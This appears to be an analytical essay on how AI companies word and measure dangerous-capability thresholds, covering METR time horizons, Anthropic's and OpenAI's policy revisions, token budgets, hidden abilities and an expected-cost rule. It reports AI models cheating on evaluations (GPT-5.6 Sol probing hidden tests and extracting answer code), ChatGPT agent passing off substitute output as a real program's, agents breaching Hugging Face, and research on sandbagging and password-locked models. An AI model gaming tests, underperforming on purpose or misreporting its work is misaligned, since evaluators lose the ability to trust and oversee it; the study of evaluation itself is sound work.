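A success rate also depends on what testers count as success. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

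METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's result and below Mythos Preview's. At 270 hours, the model would be far ahead of both.

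The highest and lowest estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is over 13 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 is smaller, at 3.4 doublings. How cheating is scored therefore matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol than the choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol would miss the hypothetical threshold of a week's work if cheating counted as failure, but would meet it on either of the other two estimates.

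Counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense if the goal is to measure whether the model can do the work, because an employer's real problems have no answer key to copy. But the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure could underestimate its ability.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, testers would leave out the cheating attempts, since the outputs were not directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution when few attempts remain, as happened in METR's evaluation. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

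Counting cheating as success makes the most sense when the dangerous ability is itself a kind of cheating. A model that breaks a test's rules by exploiting a bug has shown some skill at finding and exploiting bugs. AISI counted the runs on Zero Energy as successes even though the misconfigured router had made them easier, but real attackers also exploit misconfigured routers. Most of METR's tasks, however, measure software work, so exploiting a bug in the test environment is only weak evidence about the ability METR wanted to measure.

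METR still reached a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR didn't believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. If the threshold had been a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, whether it triggered would have depended on how METR decided to score the cheating.

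## How the wording of company thresholds decided actual cases

The 40-hour time horizon was a hypothetical threshold. Companies write their real thresholds mostly in prose, so whether a model triggers stronger safeguards can depend on a single verb. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets four thresholds, and a model can reach the one for AI research in two separate ways. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, and the company's *Path to Astra* summarises the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. The table sorts the wording of both policies by the four things that "can" leaves unspecified.

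| Threshold | Tasks | Required success | Conditions | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | "Significantly help" | None stated | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | The whole path from design to deployment | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Compared with having only the AI models of 2023 | A well-resourced team |
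| Anthropic: sabotage by the model itself | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | "Plausible" that the model could do it | People rely on the model and give it access to sensitive assets | None |
| Anthropic: AI research, by substitution | All the work of its research scientists and engineers | "Fully substitute" | At no more than about five times the cost | None |
| Anthropic: AI research, by pace | AI progress as a whole | Double the earlier rate | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Anthropic's own staff |
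| OpenAI: Critical cyber level | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of "all severity levels" in "many hardened" systems | None stated | The right tools and access | None who guides each step |

None of these thresholds specifies what share of attempts must succeed. Anthropic's research threshold includes two figures, five times the cost and double the pace, but neither is a success rate.

The verbs set very different standards. A model could "significantly help" someone while failing at much of the work, so the threshold for known weapons is close to a some-use definition. A model that could "fully substitute" for every researcher at Anthropic would have to be reliable at nearly everything they do, so that threshold effectively requires reliable mastery. The sabotage threshold is the easiest to reach because it requires only that the model could plausibly do the damage.

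A company can reasonably use different standards for different dangers. But Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons requires more help from a model than its threshold for known weapons, even though novel weapons could be worse. An expected-harm calculation would support this only if teams able to attempt a novel weapon are rare enough to offset the extra damage.

### Replacing a junior researcher

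Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. According to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026), one level was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and the other was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development.

The entry-level wording requires full automation, but only of a junior researcher's work. Suppose that work consists of ten kinds of task, and a model does nine of them better than any junior but can't do the tenth, which is keeping a project on course for several weeks. The model has not fully automated the work, but a manager might still stop hiring juniors, because one senior person could do the tenth task for several projects at once.

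On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like". This is not surprising, because Anthropic's wording did not give a success rate. The literacy specialists who judged what a "basic" reader could do also worked from a shared description, and their answers varied with the success rate in their instructions.

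The finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold probably had little practical effect. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this anyway in a report on the risk of sabotage, which it published the same day it announced the model. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every clearly more capable model.

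Anthropic's February risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### What has to double

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the entry-level threshold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the first meaning.

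In the policy's example, training uses three times as much computing power each year and also becomes three times as efficient, so the combined improvement is ninefold a year (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling the number of researchers, or each researcher's output, would not necessarily double the pace.

The April version compared actual progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. In July, version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest rate Anthropic had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Progress now has to be double each of these rates.

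Suppose that models used to gain ten points a year on some index of ability and still do, but would now gain only five without AI's help because new ideas have become harder to find. Ten points is twice the progress they would make without AI, which counts as a doubling under the April comparison but not under the July wording, because it is no faster than before. Anthropic made the change with a case like this in mind. It argued that the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", where AI speeds up the creation of better AI, and that a steady pace might just continue.

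The result of the new comparison also depends on why earlier progress was fast. Suppose now that models gained 10 points a year until 2024, 15 in 2025 and 25 in 2026. If the speed-up in 2025 had nothing to do with AI and lasted for three generations of models, the baseline is 15 points a year and progress has risen by a factor of 1.7. If AI caused the speed-up, the baseline is 10 and the factor is 2.5. Two people who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether the models have reached the threshold.

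A smaller edit made the threshold even harder to meet. In April, it required only that a continuation of the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration, but since July that further acceleration has had to seem likely.

### A factor of 1.97

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's next risk report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but seemed less sure, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Such tests can no longer show that a model is far from a threshold.

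The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, so the public statement was true but left out how close the figure was to two. That gap is also much smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not.

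In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At about the same time, it published the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

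Both figures can be right, because the 26% is the share of the work that Claude leads, while the threshold is about how fast models improve. Leading a quarter of the work doesn't imply doubling the pace. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the other 74%, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude surely helps with some of the remaining work too, so the real speed-up could be larger.

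### Twelve times as productive

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in an 11-week investigation that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

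The result depends on which models one counts. Thezvi reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models and rose to 1.9 when METR included recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Someone with access only to released models could still argue that nothing had changed apart from one jump.

METR also drew on informal polls and interviews. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. If the threshold in version 3.0 had meant a doubling of researchers' productivity, even Mythos 5 would have been well past it, going by these answers.

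Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how people could be 12 times as productive while progress only doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Her argument has two steps, and the policy's own example illustrates the first. Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold a year. An 81-fold improvement then requires efficiency to grow by a factor of 81/3, or 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3. Researchers would have to make three years of progress on efficiency in one year. In the second step, Cotra assumes that their output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

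output = √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for output growing by a factor of two to three, which would take four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first and then have to keep working faster to maintain the new pace.

The match between 10 and 12 is encouraging but weak evidence. People who enjoy working with a model may overestimate how much it helps them, and the formula is an assumption. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, for example, tripling the output would take only about five times the labour (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2).

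Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, because she considers "about twice as fast" close enough to the policy's "double". A stricter reader could object that the estimate of 1.9 is less than two, and that the interval ranges from a moderate speed-up to nearly a tripling.

Outsiders can't check the measurement in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the removal made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others speed up too.

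### A trigger based on future models

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's filing to the American financial regulator. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold and had not designated any current model as exceeding it. By 10 November, it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

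One day before that filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling they "observe or expect". The filing relied on an expected doubling, while the card covered one existing model.

Acting on expectation has an advantage because Anthropic can confirm that progress has doubled only after better models exist, and by then the research that produced them is over. Anthropic admits in the filing that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is even harder to check than a test. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't name the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR was not free to discuss the company's forecasts. Zinner found no separate announcement of the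 decision on Anthropic's website.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, it promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Its plans at the threshold include recording all critical development work, using AI to search the records for signs of trouble, and testing its models' tendencies more systematically. Once it concludes that a model crosses the threshold, it must also obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers the model.

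Anthropic did slow down somewhat later that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither measure is among the plans that version 3.4 lists for this threshold.

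### Helping a team or replacing its expert

Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026. On 9 June, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, yet the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold. The old and new wording show how it could hold both views:

| | Wording in April 2026 | Wording since May 2026 |
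| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model must do | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
| User | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a team with millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes |
| Damage the weapon could do | "Far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

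Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold if a team that would otherwise have to recruit one of the world's few hundred leading specialists can use the model instead for the whole process, from designing the agent to releasing it.

Suppose a team has a 1% chance of success alone and a 20% chance with such a specialist (invented figures). A model that raises the team's chance to 3% triples it, which most people would call significant uplift, but the model stays under the threshold because it is a poor replacement for the specialist. A model that raised the chance to 18% would probably reach the threshold. Anthropic gives no figure for how close the model has to come to the specialist, so its assessors must decide.

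It is less clear whether Mythos 5 would have met the threshold as worded in April. The statement about Mythos 5 closely resembles the old test of whether a model could "significantly help" attackers. But the old threshold also required a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, and the uplift from Mythos 5 may not have extended to such weapons. The revision made the threshold harder to reach in one way and easier in another, so readers cannot tell from the published wording alone whether the revision changed the verdict.

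The fixed comparison with 2023 is an improvement, because the gradual build-up that Jackson and colleagues warned about would now eventually reach the threshold.

A positive finding might not have changed much at Anthropic. For the novel-weapons threshold, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise governments about them. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, including security that could keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but does not promise to adopt them alone.

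### Which words did Astra meet?

OpenAI's Critical threshold is a clearer case. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached it. OpenAI attributes the change to further evidence and additional tests, not to a new definition. The second announcement required a different standard of proof, because OpenAI had to judge that Astra had reached the level rather than just be unable to rule it out.

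In OpenAI's summary, a model at the Critical level can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and work out how to attack them "across many well-protected systems" without human direction. Each part of this needs different evidence. Showing that a model can find unknown flaws requires tests on real software, because a flaw that testers planted is already known to someone. Showing that it can work without guidance requires runs in which nobody steps in, and showing that it can attack "many" systems requires a large number of different targets.

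GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy, a simulated hardened network, illustrate how separate these requirements are. The model succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, according to results AISI published in December, three months after OpenAI's decision. This is strong evidence that the model can attack a well-protected system reliably and without guidance, but AISI ran all 11 attacks on the same network, so they are little evidence that it meets the "many" requirement. Conversely, a model that found one serious flaw in each of 50 well-protected programs, after a thousand attempts per program, would meet that requirement with a success rate of 0.1%.

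The Critical level therefore requires a model to succeed against many systems, but doesn't specify how reliably. This suits cyberattacks fairly well, because an attacker can often easily try again. But the threshold would be easier to defend if OpenAI specified how many systems count as "many" and how many attempts a model may make on each.

The framework's phrase "all severity levels" is harder to interpret. OpenAI presumably means that the model's discoveries must include the most severe flaws. Under a strict reading, a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and missed trivial ones would fall short of Critical, which would be absurd. OpenAI's September summary omits the phrase.

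In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's plan to rewrite its framework, along with new monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power the company needs. OpenAI still designated the model Astra as Critical two weeks later.

Some of OpenAI's protections may now depend less on such designations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organises these protections by the stage a model has reached. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, monitors their behaviour when staff start using them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them.

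### Do companies move the thresholds?

Critics charge that companies redefine their thresholds as their models approach them. The dates give this charge some force:

| Difficult case | Change to the policy | Timing of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 February 2026: Anthropic finds it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 can replace junior researchers | Version 3.0 drops that threshold | 14 days after |
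| 9 June 2026: Anthropic says Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers | Version 3.3 replaces "significantly help" | 14 days before |
| 15 July 2026: METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the research threshold | Version 3.4 adds the comparison with the fastest earlier rate | 7 days before |
| 7 August 2026: OpenAI can't rule out that Astra has reached Critical | News of the planned rewrite | 11 days after |

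Anthropic replies that its early wording tracked the wrong thing. It says the May revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern", and it admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had made a similar argument in 2024 about its first policy, which treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more, and had since concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for those safeguards. It kept the ability only as a checkpoint that prompts further tests.

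The timing doesn't settle the dispute. A badly worded threshold causes little trouble until a model comes near it, so even a company acting in good faith would discover the problem at the last moment.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If companies were only correcting mistakes, one would expect some corrections to make thresholds easier to reach, and a few have. Anthropic lowered the damage that a novel weapon must be able to cause, and in 2025 it added a threshold for models that help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. But the changes to its research threshold mostly made it harder to reach. Anthropic replaced a junior researcher's work with that of its whole research staff, ruled out interpreting the threshold in terms of productivity, and then added a second rate that models must beat.

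OpenAI declared a threshold reached for Astra, and Anthropic declared its research threshold reached under the stricter July wording. This is evidence against the most cynical charge, that the threshold always stays just beyond what the model can do. However, Anthropic took nine months after the Opus 4.6 announcement to decide that the new threshold had been met, and its system card for Opus 4.5 had already noted that the old one was getting harder to rule out. If Anthropic had kept the 2025 wording and acted on doubt, it would have triggered its safeguards by February.

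Some critics worry more about what a company must do once a model reaches a threshold than about how the threshold is defined. In a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that version 3.0 abandoned the promise to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors do, if the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. That may be correct, but it is an argument for changing the promise and doesn't explain why the definition of the capability should change too.

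More changes are likely. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering another policy update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. A company that changes a definition could also report, for about a year, what the old wording would have implied for each new model. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos 5, we would know whether the May revision changed the conclusion about that model.

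## Whether testing can show that a capability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. If a model finds a serious flaw in a web browser, it can find such flaws at least sometimes. A thousand failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with better tools, a different prompt or more computing power.

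This makes the some-use definition easy to satisfy and hard to refute. One valid success can be enough if somebody could really use it, while a developer that denies the capability has to argue that nobody will find a way to make the model succeed. Under the mastery definition, one clear failure under good conditions counts against the capability, and proving it takes repeated success on many kinds of task. So a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has the harder case to make under the some-use definition, while whoever wants safeguards has the harder case under the mastery definition.

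A harm-based bar can also require a developer to show that a capability is absent. By the same binomial calculation as before, testers would need about 3,700 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below the 0.1% in the invented epidemic example. The result would apply only to the tools and prompts they used.

Successes also need to be checked for validity. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on computational biology, it found that models could score very highly on some tasks by looking up or remembering published results instead of doing the analysis. Those scores provided little evidence of how models would perform on novel pathogens, which the test was meant to measure.

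### Larger computing budgets

Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, and a low limit can hide an ability completely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions for Mythos Preview.

A fixed token limit cuts off long tasks first, and many capability thresholds concern long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software.

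For the leading models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of their 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace AISI had measured with the smaller budget. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a small budget can miss some of the progress between generations.

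Attackers could afford these budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. However, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so searching for the limit soon becomes expensive.

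Larger token budgets sometimes stop improving a model's results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven sets of tasks with much larger budgets than usual. On difficult medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points out of 100. On a set of short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps. When AISI tested the first version in April 2026, it was still improving at 100 million tokens.

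A plateau in performance is good evidence that increasing the budget without changing how it is used won't help, but using the same budget differently still might. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget for the medical conversations among ten separate attempts, the chance of at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%.

Whether testers should count the best of several answers depends on whether the user could tell which answer is best. On a set of unusual biology questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 45% on average and 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker could not check which answers were right.

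### Better tools and working tests

GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in one set of tests. Barnett and Thiergart report that after researchers built better software around the model, without changing the model itself, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A company with a threshold of 50% would have wrongly concluded from the first result that the model fell below it.

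Problems with a test can also make a model seem to lack a capability. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs programs, when its behaviour seemed to change. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, instead of carrying out long series of searches and calculations as it had before. It then scored lower than the older model o3 on some of the questions.

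In other cases a model fails before it reaches the part of the test that measures the capability. Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through to reach the equipment. AISI says this failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Training that hides an ability

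Refusal training is one way to hide an ability, though a little further training can often undo it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme method. They trained small models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

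On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must have kept the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one group of problems often restored performance on other groups too, even those with a different password. When no good examples were available but the researchers could score the model's answers, rewarding the better answers usually recovered the ability too.

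Recovery was incomplete when the examples came from a weaker model, however many there were. This is a serious limitation for abilities that exceed those of humans, because nobody could write the examples. Recovery also fell well short when models had to explain the faults in a program, even with good examples. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards, and hid the abilities in a simple way, so they don't show how much ability further training would reveal in a current model.

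One way to check the testers is to give them a model with a known hidden ability and see whether they find it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A dishonest developer could train it to do this, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about a model with goals of its own, which might recognise a test of its hacking skills and deliberately fail. They argue that this is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

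Repeated runs help when failures are partly due to chance. But if a model recognises the test every time and fails on purpose, a thousand failures may be no more informative than one. Successes remain good evidence of a capability, because a model without the skill to break into a computer can't fake a break-in.

The danger from undiscovered abilities depends on who would use them. To assess the risk of misuse by people, testers only have to find the abilities an attacker could find. But a model that acted against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no person had found.

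### What testers can rule out

Testers can still support a limited claim of absence, such as "a novice with this model, ordinary tools and $10,000 of computing power could not do this today". Barnett and Thiergart accept that such claims are possible in principle for misuse, if the testers are better than the attackers at getting results from the model. A developer has some advantages, because it can test a version that doesn't refuse requests and can train it further. The developer loses these advantages if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of 2024 fell well short of this standard, and doubted that testers could match a hostile government.

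Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies used to argue that their models were safe by pointing to low test scores, since a model that failed a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. A company can no longer use a test this way once its models pass it. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts achieved.

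### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse for biological and similar weapons, although it had not determined that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. The threshold concerned significant help for people with a basic technical background. Anthropic explained that its policy also required the safeguards if it had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below the threshold.

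The company's main trial asked groups of eight to ten people to spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans by people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. These are some of the results Anthropic published, with the bars it had set:

| Test | Result for Opus 4 | Bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
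| Planning trial | 2.53 times the score without the model | Up to 2.8 is acceptable, 5 or more adds significant risk |
| First long virology task | 83%, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the capability out, above 80% points to it |
| Second long virology task | 72%, with five attempts | Same |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

The planning result was below the threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the capability out. This was sensible, because each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true average without the model was 12% instead of 25%, the average with the model was more than five times as high.

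Anthropic lacked evidence that the model's help would work in practice. All the participants made critical mistakes in their plans, and the experts who questioned the model found errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic also said it was unsure how results on paper translate into real-world uplift. This evidence would not have met a reliable-mastery threshold.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Part of the answer is that Anthropic "ruled out" a capability by judging how far the results were from the bar. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, raised scores by a factor of 1.70 in the same trial, and Anthropic ruled the capability out for it.

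### The High rating for ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached its High level for biology, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

ChatGPT agent did show signs of progress. SecureBio chose ten biology questions that required finding obscure publications and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people who already had laboratory experience.

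Other results, however, showed weaknesses. The model did no better than its predecessors on 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, and it scored below the median scientist with a PhD at correcting laboratory procedures. The experts found that it still gave wrong details that could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work. When it failed to run a program for designing proteins, it wrote substitutes and presented their output as the program's.

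OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models had already been close to High, and several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold. This is a good reason not to wait for one dramatic result. Fortune (2025) quotes a public post by Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI later gave one of its GPT-5 models the same rating for the same reason.

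Both decisions may have been false alarms. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with the leading models of mid-2025 found no clear effect on its main outcome, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

### Does ignorance become a trigger?

Critics can object that a company following this approach acts on uncertainty. If no dangerous capability can be ruled out completely, the safeguards would apply to every model permanently. They would also affect ordinary users, since Anthropic concedes that its filters may occasionally block legitimate requests.

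The usual reply, that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, doesn't establish how likely the danger must be before a company adds safeguards. A company can remove safeguards it turns out not to need, as Anthropic said it might do for Opus 4, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. Without a minimum likelihood, though, this reasoning would justify safeguards for any model with the slightest chance of being dangerous.

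Let q be the probability that the model has the capability. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, and L the loss from a miss, beyond what the safeguards would have cost. If the company applies the safeguards, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − q)C. If it doesn't, the expected cost is qL. It should therefore apply them when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which is the same as

q > C / (C + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million. If the model has the capability and the company releases it unprotected, there is a 2% chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. Subtracting the $50 million cost of the safeguards leaves an L of $950 million. The company should act when q is above 50 / 1,000, or 5%. If a miss and a false alarm were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%.

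Under this rule, failed tests can be enough to avoid the safeguards even though they prove nothing for certain. Suppose the company thinks before testing that there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability. Its tests would detect the capability 80% of the time if it were there, and would never report it by mistake. If they find nothing, the probability falls to

q = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 7.9%

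This is still above 5%, so the company should apply the safeguards. If the tests would detect the capability 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 4.1%, and the company could omit them.

The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Experiments with password-locked models can show how often testers find an ability hidden on purpose, but abilities nobody knows about may be harder to find.

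The rule also works with any definition of the capability, but the inputs change. For the same model, the some-use definition gives a higher q than the mastery definition. It usually also gives a lower L, because it includes models that succeed only occasionally.

Whoever estimates L strongly influences the result. The developer pays most of C, but other people bear most of L. If the company in the example counted only a tenth of the damage, the expected damage would be $100 million, L would be $50 million and its bar would rise from 5% to 50%. It would then release the model without safeguards even if it thought there was a 30% chance that the model had the capability. This is a good reason for somebody outside the company to set L.
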